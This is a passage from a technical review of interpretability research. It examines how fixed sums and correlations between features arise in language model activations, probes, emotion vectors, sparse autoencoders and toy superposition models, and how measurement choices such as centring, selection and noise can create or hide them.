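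In a model with RMSNorm, that explanation can't apply to the next block, which receives the same input from a longer activation as from a shorter one if they point the same way. The benefit would have to come in later blocks, because each block adds an output whose size doesn't depend on the length of the stream, so a longer activation changes less. *Angular Steering* instead recommends rotating the activation without changing its length, since normalisation removes any change in length. But rotation doesn't avoid the shrinkage, because rotating x by 27° towards v gives the next block the same input as adding v at half the length of x. A direct test would apply unrelated probes to the normalised activations with and without steering and check whether their scores fall by the predicted percentage.

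### Probabilities of hidden states

Features can also have a fixed sum because of what they mean. If a model represents how likely a text is to be in English, French or some other language, those probabilities should add to 1, although no step in the network forces the corresponding activations to do so.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such probabilities in small transformers. They generated the training data with hidden Markov models, which produce tokens while moving at random between states that a reader can't see. An ideal reader keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates it after every token. For each possible next state, the reader multiplies the probability of each current state by the chance that it emits the observed token and moves to that next state, then adds the products. Dividing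 each of these sums by their total makes the new probabilities add to 1.

One of their examples repeats a fixed 0, a fixed 1 and a random bit. A reader who starts with no information gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1. It is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the random bit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If a 0 follows, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The reader now expects 0 and 1 with equal probability, just as at the start, but knows that the next token is not the random bit.

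The main experiment used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. The probabilities of three states correspond to a point in a triangle, and for Mess3 the ideal reader's points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations solely to predict the next token. They then used linear regression to predict the ideal reader's probabilities from the final layer's activations. The predictions reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

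The structure emerged gradually during training. When the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the data, the structure also appeared in the other 80%. When they shuffled the ideal probabilities among the inputs, the regression mapped all the activations to the centre of the triangle. The result is therefore not just a product of projecting many dimensions onto two.

However, the regression itself guarantees that the predicted probabilities add to 1. Whenever the targets have a fixed sum, a linear regression with a constant term gives predictions with the same sum, even if its inputs are random numbers. In the shuffled test, the regression predicted 1/3 for every state, and these predictions also add to 1. Adding up the predictions therefore can't test whether the network holds the sum fixed. The evidence that the network tracks the probabilities is the position of each input within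 the triangle.

A second process produces two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 distinct sets of ideal probabilities, many of which predict the same next token. The activations of all the layers together represented these sets well, but no single layer did. Distances between inputs in the fitted representation closely matched distances between the ideal probabilities (R² = 0.95) and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network represented distinctions that don't affect the prediction of the next token but do affect predictions of later ones.

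Follow-up work suggests that the geometry is common but not inevitable. Shai and colleagues report that Keenan Pepper found it in recurrent networks, which process tokens one at a time. They also report that Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves the second task perfectly without representing the probabilities linearly. The original experiments used at most five hidden states and three tokens, and didn't test whether the networks use these probabilities to compute the next update. Natural language would have more hidden states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a language model could store the probabilities only in compressed form, which might not preserve an exact sum.

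### Categories and simplices

Mutually exclusive categories, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, might also hold a sum fixed. Park and colleagues argue that language models represent such categories as the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. They estimated vectors for 957 concepts in the language model Gemma, using categories from the lexical database WordNet.

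In their theory, an ideal vector for a single concept such as "animal" has the same dot product with the unembedding vector of every animal word and a dot product of zero with those of all other words. Adding it to the final activation raises the logits of all animal words equally, so it makes animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. Suppose mammal words have a total probability of 0.2, bird words 0.1 and non-animal words 0.7. If the vector triples exp(z) for every animal word, the probabilities become 0.375, 0.19 and 0.44. Mammal and bird both rise, even though no word belongs to both categories, because the added probability comes from non-animal words.

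A simplex describes the angles and lengths of the category vectors, not their strengths in an activation. Any four vectors whose end points don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron. For the four strengths to add to 1, each activation would have to be a weighted average of the corners, plus parts unrelated to the categories. In the ideal theory, this is true of the unembedding vectors of animal words, since each word is at the corner of its own category. The activations that the model computes from text have no such restriction.

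The simplices also may not reflect anything the model has learned. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with nonsense categories, each made of about a hundred unrelated objects, and found simplices there too. They also found that animal categories still formed simplices after they replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones. They attribute this to the number of dimensions, 2,048 in the Gemma model. In a space that large, a few random points almost always form a simplex, and random directions are nearly at right angles. The analysis also begins with whitening, which equalises the spread of the unembedding vectors in all directions and pushes them further towards right angles.

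Park replied with new comparisons, mostly to defend a separate claim that the vector for a broad concept, such as animal, is at right angles to the difference between it and the vector for a narrower one, such as mammal. Randomly shuffled words gave the same right angles as long as each narrow set of words lay inside its broad set. When he broke this overlap by estimating the vectors from separate parts of the data, the right angles disappeared for shuffled words but remained for unshuffled ones. This is evidence that the model's geometry reflects the hierarchy of meanings. His only argument about the simplices was that they follow naturally from giving each concept a vector with a definite length, and he acknowledged that words scatter somewhat around the corners. The existence of a simplex is therefore very weak evidence of a constraint.

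How tightly individual examples gather at the corners would be more informative. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews work on neural collapse, in which the final layer of an image or text classifier maps the examples of each category ever closer to one corner of a simplex, and later work that extends the idea to next-token prediction. If all examples sit exactly at the corners, each has a strength of 1 for its own category and 0 for the others, so the strengths always sum to 1. Equal angles between the corners are much weaker evidence of a fixed sum, because subtracting the average from any K perpendicular vectors of equal length gives every pair a cosine of −1/(K − 1), whether or not the categories mean anything.

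### A limit on how many concepts are active

Features could also compete because a network can keep only a limited number active at once. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) measured such a limit, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, they computed a direction that, on average over many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They then approximated each activation as a positively weighted sum of a few of these directions.

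In the middle layers, after about 25 directions in the median case, adding more improved the approximation no more than adding random ones would. These directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the activations, so the limit applies to a small part of what the model represents.

A second experiment tested how many items fit at once. The model read lists of 80 words, and the researchers counted a word as present if it was among the 25 highest-scoring words in at least one middle layer. With unrelated words, only about six of those read so far were present at any time, and one or two in any single layer. With words from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model representing the category through its members rather than remembering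 each word. When the list switched from animals to colours, colour words replaced the animal words almost immediately.

Some of this displacement comes from the use of ranks. A layer's top 25 always has 25 words, so one can enter only if another leaves, even if no score falls. But the ranking doesn't explain why so few unrelated words fit, since they filled only one or two of the 25 places in a layer.

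The result is best understood as an upper limit on how much can be active at once, and the limit varies with the context. Below that limit, one concept can become active without another fading. When the researchers told the model to think about two concepts at once, it could represent both at the same token, though it had trouble holding a concept while solving a multi-step arithmetic problem. Anger and politeness would therefore compete mainly when other concepts or a demanding task had already used most of the model's capacity.

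## How are correlations between features measured, and when does the measurement create them?

A negative correlation between anger and politeness scores can come from the texts, the network, or the way researchers choose inputs and build scores. Noise makes a real trade-off look weaker than it is. Some methods instead create negative correlations by forcing a set of scores to add to a constant on every input. When one score rises, others must fall, even if the network itself has no such trade-off.

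### What the common measures compare

Researchers use four main measures of dependence between features.

| Measure | What it compares | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between vectors | The directions of two probes or steering vectors | The examples behind the vectors, the layer, and any average the researcher subtracts |
| Correlation of probe scores | Two scores over a set of inputs | The mix of inputs, the unit (tokens or whole texts), noise, and overlap between the probes |
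| Correlation of labels | Two labels over a set of texts | The labelling rules, such as whether a text can have two labels |
| Co-activation of latents | How often, or how strongly, two sparse autoencoder latents are active together | The size of the dictionary, how often each latent is active, and any limit on the number of active latents |

The cosine between two vectors can be computed without a corpus, but the vectors depend on the examples used to build them. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, built vectors for six emotions in three models that process both text and images. They used seven sources, including stories and photographs of faces, and compared the pattern of similarities among the six emotions. The patterns matched closely across models when the source was the same (a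 median of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but less closely within the same model when the source changed (0.66). In vectors built from one collection of face photographs, disgust was unusually close to happiness, while in those from most other sources it was near anger.

The measured similarity also depends on the layer. In one small model, the average cosine similarity among emotion vectors was 0.96 a quarter of the way through the network, 0.36 halfway and 0.93 at the end (Jeong, 2026, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*).

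Labelling rules can create correlations between labels. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) built emotion vectors from 7,417 texts that each had exactly one of eight emotion labels. The eight on-off labels for each text always sum to one, so if the emotions were equally common, every pair of labels would correlate at −1/7, or about −0.14. This correlation does not measure how often anger and fear occur together, because the selection left out every text with both labels.

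The correlation between two probes' scores often agrees with the cosine between the probes, and part of that agreement follows from the mathematics. If activations varied equally in every direction, the two measures would be equal, whatever the probes represented. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) compared them for all 14,535 pairs of 171 emotion vectors in the language model Gemma 2 27B. The cosines closely matched the token-by-token correlations of the scores (r = 0.907).

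Hollowell takes this as evidence that the geometry of the vectors governs how they respond to natural text. But the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.987, so they must give nearly the same scores on almost any text. Randomly rotating the whole set of vectors would be a useful control, because it keeps every cosine but removes the emotional meaning. The evidence would be stronger if the rotated vectors gave a much lower match.

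### Choosing the inputs and the unit

Selecting inputs by their scores can make independent features negatively correlated. Suppose two independent on-off features are each on in 10% of texts, and a researcher keeps only the texts where at least one is on. Among those texts, each feature is on in 53% but both are on in only 5%, so their correlation is −0.9 instead of 0.

Hollowell's comparison used this kind of selection, covering the 723 of 47,274 documents that most strongly activated some emotion vector. The distortion for any one pair of emotions is probably much smaller than in the example, since most of these documents were selected for other emotions. Still, the result applies to strongly emotional passages and may differ for ordinary text.

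The sign of a correlation can depend on whether it is computed over tokens or whole texts. Suppose half the letters in a collection have no emotional content, so every token scores 0 for both anger and politeness. In the other letters, half the tokens score 2 for anger and 0 for politeness, and the rest score the reverse. Over all tokens, the two features correlate at −0.33. But each letter's average scores are either (0, 0) or (1, 1), so the correlation over letters is +1. Both results are correct, because anger and politeness occur in the same letters but at different tokens.

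This difference probably matters for emotion scores. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that emotion vectors in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase. They wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply. Scores at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with scores a few tokens later, at the colon just before the reply. Averaging over the whole conversation would mix the two sets of scores.

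A single token on which related features all score very high can also inflate the correlations between them. For 90 of Hollowell's 171 emotion vectors, the highest-scoring token in the corpus was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Eight of the ten vectors in a family of joyful emotions peaked on the same token, a digit in a placeholder for someone's name. These shared peaks seem to have had little effect on the correlations, however. When Hollowell left out every token with an extreme score on any emotion, the match between cosines and correlations fell only from 0.907 to 0.894. Subtracting each document's average scores, so that differences in topic between documents no longer counted, also made little difference (0.895).

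### How noise hides a fixed sum

A probe score contains the feature's strength plus an error. The score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the strength. If the errors are independent of the strengths and of each other, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Random measurement error weakens the observed correlation between features, an effect statisticians call attenuation. For example, two features with a fixed sum have a true correlation of −1. If the scores for both have a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation is −0.6, which makes an exact trade-off look like a loose one.

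Testing the whole set doesn't distinguish a fixed sum measured with noise from a loose trade-off measured without it. Three interchangeable features with a fixed sum have true correlations of −0.5. If each score has a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlations are −0.3. The variance of the total is 1.2, all of it from noise, and the smallest eigenvalue is 0.4. These values match those in an earlier table for three noise-free features in a loose trade-off. More inputs would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't separate the two cases.

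Determining whether noise alone explains the variable total requires an independent estimate of the noise. One could rewrite each text in different words, score both versions and use the correlation between the scores to estimate reliability. If reliability is 0.6 for all three features, noise alone explains the variable total, and the data are consistent with a fixed sum. The estimate has to be accurate, because with two features and an observed correlation of −0.6, a reliability of 0.6 implies a true correlation of −1, but a reliability of 0.8 implies only −0.75.

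Averaging over tokens also changes the reliability. If a feature's strength is constant throughout a passage and each token adds an independent error, the average of ten scores with a reliability of 0.6 has a reliability of 0.94. The observed correlation between two features whose strengths have a fixed sum would then change from −0.6 to −0.94 without any change in the network.

Independent errors only move correlations towards zero, so they can't create a trade-off. But the errors in two scores are often correlated, because both probes use the same activation. In the two-feature example, the observed correlation changes from −0.6 to −0.8 if the errors correlate at −0.5, and to −0.4 if they correlate at +0.5.

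### Why Anthropic's emotion vectors add to zero

The 171 emotion vectors that Anthropic published in April 2026 are the main example of a sum created by the method. Sofroniew and colleagues listed emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories in which a character experiences each one. For each emotion, it wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The researchers recorded the model's activations on every story and averaged them from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions, which makes the 171 vectors sum to zero.

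The description of this method is enough to derive a constraint on the scores. The derivation is separate from the paper's experimental findings. Write μᵢ for the average activation on stories about emotion i, and m for the mean of all K averages. The emotion vector is vᵢ = μᵢ − m, so

v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K = (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_K) − K m = 0

The score of emotion i on an activation x is the dot product vᵢ·x. Adding up the scores gives

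v₁·x + v₂·x + … + v_K·x = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K)·x = 0

The scores therefore add to zero on every activation, even one made of random numbers.

To clean the vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues also ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main directions in which its activations varied (enough to explain 50% of the variance), and removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along these directions. The vectors still sum to zero after this step, because removing a direction from every vector has the same effect on their sum as removing it from the sum itself.

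Khan and colleagues point out that this constraint applies to their eight vectors. For each emotion, they subtracted the average of the other seven, which gives the centred vector multiplied by 8/7. The eight vectors therefore also add to zero and span at most seven dimensions.

### How centring changes the scores

Before centring, the score of emotion i on an activation x is μᵢ·x. Centring subtracts the average of all the emotions' scores on that activation.

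| Input | Uncentred scores for anger, fear and joy | Average | Centred scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 4, 5, 9 | 6 | −2, −1, 3 |
| Joy rises by 3 | 4, 5, 12 | 7 | −3, −2, 5 |
| All three rise by 10 | 14, 15, 19 | 16 | −2, −1, 3 |

Suppose scores for joy, anger and fear are centred by subtracting the average of the three. If the uncentred joy score rises by 3 and the other two don't change, the average rises by 1. The centred joy score then rises by only 2, and the centred scores for anger and fear each fall by 1. A researcher who sees only the centred scores might conclude that joy suppresses anger and fear.

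This leak is much smaller with 171 vectors. If one uncentred score rises by 3 and the rest stay the same, each of the other centred scores falls by 3/171, or about 0.018. But emotions rarely change one at a time in real text. Hollowell repeated Anthropic's method on Gemma and found a family of 24 joyful emotions. If the uncentred scores of all 24 rise by 3, each of the other 147 centred scores falls by 0.42.

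Centring also hides any change common to all the emotions. In the last row of the table, every uncentred score rises by 10 and the centred scores stay the same. Centred scores therefore can't show that one text expresses every emotion more strongly than another. A centred score measures how strongly an activation matches one emotion compared with the average emotion, so a negative score for sadness doesn't mean the text contains no sadness.

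Rescaling each vector to length 1 can stop the scores from summing to zero. Suppose the centred scores are −2, −1 and 3, and the vectors have lengths of 2, 2 and 3. After rescaling, the scores are −1, −0.5 and 1, which add to −0.5. But if we weight each new score by its vector's original length, the sum is still 2 × (−1) + 2 × (−0.5) + 3 × 1 = 0. The smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix therefore remains zero.

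The lengths of Hollowell's vectors had a standard deviation of about 22% of their average in the layers around the one he analysed, so an unweighted sum of rescaled scores would usually vary. Standardising the scores, as Sofroniew and colleagues did for part of their analysis, has a similar effect.

A constant total is therefore not evidence that emotions compete inside the model, and neither is a zero eigenvalue or a fall in the other scores after steering. Adding the centred vector vⱼ to an activation raises the score for vⱼ by the square of the vector's length, and because the total is constant, the other scores must together fall by the same amount.

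### How centring changes the cosines

K centred vectors of equal length have an average cosine of −1/(K − 1), the same value as the correlations between parts of a fixed sum. This average is negligible for 171 vectors but is −0.2 for the six emotion vectors that Xing and colleagues centred. They then removed neutral directions and rescaled the vectors to length 1, so the final average can differ from −0.2 if the lengths were unequal before rescaling. In a set this small, a moderately negative cosine is the baseline.

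Even in a large set, the sign of a cosine depends on what one subtracts from the vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues found negative cosines between emotions such as joy and sadness. Jeong tested small language models and found no negative cosines, even between opposites. In one model, "happy" and "sad" had a cosine of +0.32, slightly below the average of +0.36 over all pairs. Jeong concludes that Anthropic's method of subtracting a mean doesn't transfer to small models.

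But Jeong subtracted the average activation on neutral text, while Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the mean across emotions. Subtracting a neutral average leaves in place whatever all emotional texts have in common, which makes every pair of vectors more alike. We can estimate what centring would have done. For 20 vectors of length 1 with an average cosine of 0.36, the mean vector has a squared length of about 0.39. If "happy" and "sad" both overlap with this mean as much as a typical emotion does, centring changes their cosine to

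(0.32 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) ≈ −0.11

Much of the apparent difference between the models could therefore come from the choice of baseline. Jeong also warns against overinterpreting the positive cosines, because activations in these models point in similar directions even for unrelated sentences. In the same model, activations for 20 neutral factual sentences had an average cosine of 0.81.

The broad layout of the emotions depends less on centring. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) repeated Anthropic's study on two open models. Its formula removes neutral directions but does not subtract the mean across emotions, so the vectors need not add to zero. The main axis of variation still correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, at up to 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other, compared with 0.81 for Claude. This is unsurprising, because principal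 component analysis, the standard method for finding such axes, subtracts the mean first.

### Single axes, forced choices and limits on active latents

If happiness is scored by projecting activations onto the happy vector minus the sad vector, and sadness is the negative of that score, the two scores must add to zero. A text that is both very happy and very sad then gets the same scores as one that is neither. Separate probes for happiness and sadness could distinguish the two texts.

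Centring can create such an axis between groups of emotions. Khan and colleagues built an axis by subtracting the average of four negative emotions (sadness, anger, fear and disgust) from the average of four positive ones (joy, love, excitement and gratitude). Centring makes the eight vectors add to zero before rescaling, so the total positive score equals minus the total negative score on every text. The two groups would look like perfect opposites even if the model represented positive and negative emotions independently.

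A multinomial probe chooses among several categories. Sofroniew and colleagues trained one to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker felt, including emotions that the speaker hid or didn't express. Its accuracy was 39% to 83%, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But its highest-scoring passages in ordinary documents contained little discernible emotion, so the researchers suspected it had overfitted. The probabilities from a multinomial probe usually have to add to 1, even when none of its categories applies. Separate yes-or-no probes for each emotion don't have this constraint.

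Some sparse autoencoders keep a fixed number of latents active on every token and set the rest to zero. Suppose the limit is two, and three latents would otherwise have strengths of 5, 4 and 3. The first two stay active. If the third rises to 4.5, the second drops from 4 to 0, even though the activation may contain as much evidence for it as before. With thousands of latents, the limit adds almost nothing to the average correlation, but it can have a large effect on latents near the cutoff. The limit fixes only the number of active latents, so their total strength can still vary.

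### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers sometimes deliberately require values to add up to a fixed total. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which tries to determine whether a model represents a statement as true without using truth labels. The method relies on the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add to 1.

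For each yes-or-no question, the researchers create one text that answers "yes" and another that answers "no". They subtract the average activation of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect which word is present. They then train a probe to give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no", by minimising the average of

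(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add to 1. The second part penalises the uninformative answer of 0.5 for both. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two probabilities of 0.9 give 1.45.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues objected that many properties other than truth also satisfy this rule. For example, a probe could return 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" whenever the question mentions a city, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. This probe ignores whether the answer is correct, but its loss is zero because its two probabilities always add to 1 and are never uncertain. They proved that the same construction works for any yes-or-no property of the questions.

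The proof shows that the loss can't single out truth, but not that a linear probe could read every such property from real activations, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested real models. In one experiment, they added one of two irrelevant words, chosen at random, to questions about film reviews. The method found probes that distinguished the two words rather than the sentiment of the review.

If a probe is trained to make its probabilities for a statement and its negation add to 1, sums of 1 reflect the training objective and are not evidence that the model's beliefs are consistent. A better test would train a probe on labelled statements one at a time, with no rule about negations, and then check whether its probabilities for new statements and their negations add to 1.

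### Do uncertain models have competing latents?

*Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) reports that negative correlations between latents are stronger when a model is uncertain, and interprets these correlations as competition between concepts. The experiments tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Harshavardhan sampled 20 answers to each question, measured how much their first words varied, and selected 200 questions with highly varied answers and 200 with more consistent ones.

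For each question, he computed the latents at the last token in 13 layers. He kept latents with an average strength above 0.01, reduced these to 300 per layer, and calculated the correlation between every pair across the questions in each group. A layer's "rivalry score" is the 5th percentile of these correlations, so a more negative score means stronger rivalry. The correlation distributions differed significantly between uncertain and confident questions in layers 0 (p = 5.3 × 10⁻²⁶) and 12 (p = 5.8 × 10⁻⁵), with stronger rivalry for uncertain questions.

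Some of this rivalry would appear even if the latents were independent. A correlation calculated from 200 questions has a sampling error of about 0.07, so around 5% of independent pairs would have correlations below −0.12. The exact value depends on how often the latents are active, because two rarely active latents can't have a strongly negative correlation. A difference in rivalry between the groups could therefore arise just because latents are active more often on one group of questions.

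The p-values are also too small. The test treats the 44,850 pairs formed by 300 latents as independent observations, but they all come from the same 200 questions in each group. A safer test would repeatedly reassign the 400 questions to two groups at random and check how often a difference as large as the observed one appears.

Harshavardhan argues that using a single dataset rules out differences in topic and format, but that dataset, PopQA, includes questions about several kinds of fact, such as occupations, authors and places of birth. A question usually asks for only one fact, so latents that respond to different kinds of question would be negatively correlated. If the uncertain group contains a more even mix of question types, it would show more negative correlation even without competition between possible answers. Calculating the correlations separately for each question type would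 test this.

The result at layer 0 makes such an explanation more likely. Before any attention takes place, the last token's activation depends only on that token, so it can't contain information about the rest of the question. Harshavardhan suggests that uncertainty is already present at that point, but either the activations come from after the first attention block, or the groups differ in their last tokens.

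A second experiment tested whether the rival latents affect the answers. For each of the 20 most strongly rival pairs in layer 10, Harshavardhan subtracted one latent's vector from the other's and steered the model along the difference on 50 uncertain questions. At the lowest strength, this changed 20% of the answers on average, compared with 14% for a random direction, a gap of three answers out of 50. Steering along the difference changed more answers than the random direction for 15 of the 20 pairs.

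Random directions are a weak comparison, because any two latents are likely to give a direction that has more effect on the model than a random one. Pairs of latents that aren't negatively correlated would be a fairer control. Harshavardhan chose layer 10 because the gap in rivalry scores was largest there, but the difference was significant only at two other layers.

In the third experiment, Harshavardhan tried to predict whether individual answers were correct. Measuring a correlation takes many inputs, so the score for each question was instead the 5th percentile of the cosines between the vectors of the 50 most active latents. It ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 69% of the time, compared with 81% for the probability of the model's most likely next token. The score may be a useful signal of uncertainty, but it measures angles between vectors rather than correlations between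 activation strengths, so this result doesn't support the claim that the latents suppress one another.

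## How do correlations in the data shape the directions that networks and sparse autoencoders learn?

Correlations between features influence which directions a network learns, as well as the scores that researchers compute from the trained network. Training reduces a network's average error on its data, and the arrangement of directions with the lowest error depends on which features tend to occur together. The cosine between the directions for anger and politeness may therefore partly reflect how often angry texts in the training data were also polite. The same applies to the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

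### Toy models and interference as noise

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers study this question in small networks whose features they choose themselves. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks that compress K feature strengths f into an activation Df with only m entries, where m is smaller than K. The network then reconstructs the strengths as

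f̂ = ReLU(DᵀDf + b)

Each feature's direction is also its probe. The list b contains one constant, called a bias, for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

With five features and two dimensions, the arrangement the network learned depended on how often the features were active. When they were active on most inputs, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network represented four of them, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, all five formed the pentagon described earlier.

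When two features are independent, interference from one carries no information about the other, so Elhage and colleagues treated it as noise that a network must tolerate or filter out. The ReLU removes negative interference with an absent feature, and a slightly negative bias lets it remove small positive interference too.

They then made some of the features dependent. In correlated sets, all the features were present or absent together, though their strengths varied independently. In anti-correlated sets, at most one feature was present at a time. When the network had enough dimensions, correlated features got perpendicular directions. With fewer dimensions, their directions had a positive cosine. When the features were also active more often, each correlated pair merged into a single direction halfway between the two, and the network no longer represented the difference between them.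 Anti-correlated features tended to get directions with negative cosines, often exactly opposite ones.

Two features that never occur together can point in opposite directions along a single line without interfering with each other. If two features that always occur together were arranged this way, they would partly cancel every time.

As noted earlier, features with perpendicular directions can still have correlated strengths, and these features are an example. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear which of their findings would generalise to real networks.

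### When interference helps

Prieto and colleagues argue that interference can be described as noise only when features are rare and weakly correlated. They used the same kind of autoencoder but took the features from real text. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia. These "bag of words" inputs have realistic correlations, and the researchers still know every feature. The training set had about 1.6 million inputs.

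The reconstruction of one word has two parts besides the bias:

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( |dᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

The signal is the word's own contribution, |dᵢ|² fᵢ, and the interference is the sum over the other words. Suppose two words always appear together with f₁ = f₂, and the activation has only one entry. If both directions are 1/√2 (about 0.71), the signal is 0.5 f₁ and the interference is 0.5 f₂. The total is exactly f₁, so the reconstruction is perfect even though half of it comes from interference.

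The general argument is easiest without the ReLU and with all strengths measured from their averages. The matrix DᵀD with the lowest error is then P, the projection onto the m directions in which the feature strengths vary most. If the covariance matrix has a rank of at most m, meaning that all the variation lies in m dimensions, the reconstruction is exact. The signal is Pᵢᵢ fᵢ, so the interference must supply the rest:

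interference = (1 − Pᵢᵢ) fᵢ

The interference is then proportional to the feature itself and reinforces the signal. In real text, the covariance matrix is only approximately low-rank, so the variation outside the m dimensions remains as error. A ReLU network can filter out part of this error while still benefiting from the interference.

A fixed sum is a special case of low rank. As shown earlier, it gives the covariance matrix a zero eigenvalue, so K features with a fixed sum vary in at most K − 1 dimensions. Take a collection in which every text is in English, French or Finnish. Two dimensions are enough for the three features, and the best linear autoencoder has 2/3 on the diagonal of P and −1/3 everywhere else. The reconstruction of English is

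(2/3) f₁ − (1/3) f₂ − (1/3) f₃

The strengths, measured from their averages, add to zero, so f₂ + f₃ equals −f₁ and the result is f₁. The three directions are 120° apart, with a cosine of −0.5. Here the negative cosines produce interference that helps.

A network can learn a fixed sum from its data in this way and then produce the same sum for inputs whose true strengths add to something else. Suppose this autoencoder receives a text in both English and French, so that the true strengths are 1, 1 and 0. The reconstruction is 0.67, 0.67 and −0.33, which still adds to 1 because the two-dimensional activation cannot represent a change in the total. An earlier section suggested using bilingual texts to test whether a fixed sum comes only from the data. This example shows that the sum could stay fixed on such texts even if the network originally learned it from the data.

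Prieto and colleagues also compare how large the weights must be. If a network reconstructs each feature from its own signal and filters out the interference, every direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to about K. With the projection P, they add up to exactly m. For 10,000 words and an activation of 200 entries, the totals are about 10,000 and 200. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, therefore favours the solution that uses correlations. The two totals are not fully comparable, because the solution with the smaller one gives an accurate reconstruction only to the extent that the data have low rank.

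### From a circle to opposite pairs

Prieto and colleagues built artificial data with 12 features arranged like the months of a year to see when each solution appears. Neighbouring months tended to be on together, and the correlations formed an essentially two-dimensional cycle. They trained autoencoders with and without a ReLU for different activation sizes m.

| Entries in the activation | Directions learned with a ReLU |
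|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | A circle that matches the correlations, as in the autoencoder without a ReLU |
| 6 to 10 | Opposite pairs, with the ReLU removing negative interference |
| 12 | Perpendicular directions, with no trace of the cycle |

The change at six dimensions is expected because six opposite pairs need exactly that many. The correlations in the data were the same throughout, but they were visible in the angles only when dimensions were scarce. Two networks trained on the same text could therefore have very different cosines for the same pair of concepts because one network is wider.

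The Wikipedia autoencoder, which represents 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, also arranged the real months in a circle. January appears near February and December more often than near August. Plotting the data along its two main axes of variation gives the same circle without any network. A linear decoder recovered the month features with an R² of 0.98, although none of their directions were perpendicular. This supports the claim that the network relies on helpful interference rather than on the ReLU to reconstruct the months.

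Words for seasonal events had directions near those of the months when the events occur, so "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". When all the months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancelled. "Beatles" depended even more on its context. Its reconstruction was close to zero when the word appeared alone, but the R² was above 0.5 with its usual context. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of validation inputs containing the word.

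A linear probe along the "Beatles" direction would give a positive score to a text that mentions only the band members' surnames. Prieto and colleagues found that the ReLU and a negative bias suppress such false positives in the autoencoder's output, but a probe that only projects the activation onto the direction has neither. The probe would detect the topic, and researchers could easily mistake it for a detector of the word.

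Directions that group by meaning are also weak evidence that a network represents each concept accurately. With an activation of 200 entries, words about medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate groups, although the network reconstructed many of them poorly. The groups were visible even among words with an R² below 0.3. They became weaker as the activation grew to 800 entries and returned when the researchers added weight decay. Apparently, a word's neighbours can determine its direction before the network has enough capacity to tell them apart.

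Different mechanisms can coexist in one network. In an autoencoder whose activation vector had 800 entries, a linear decoder was good enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a non-linear one. As the number of entries increased, the directions for months became perpendicular sooner than the directions for Roman numerals, which are rarer in the text.

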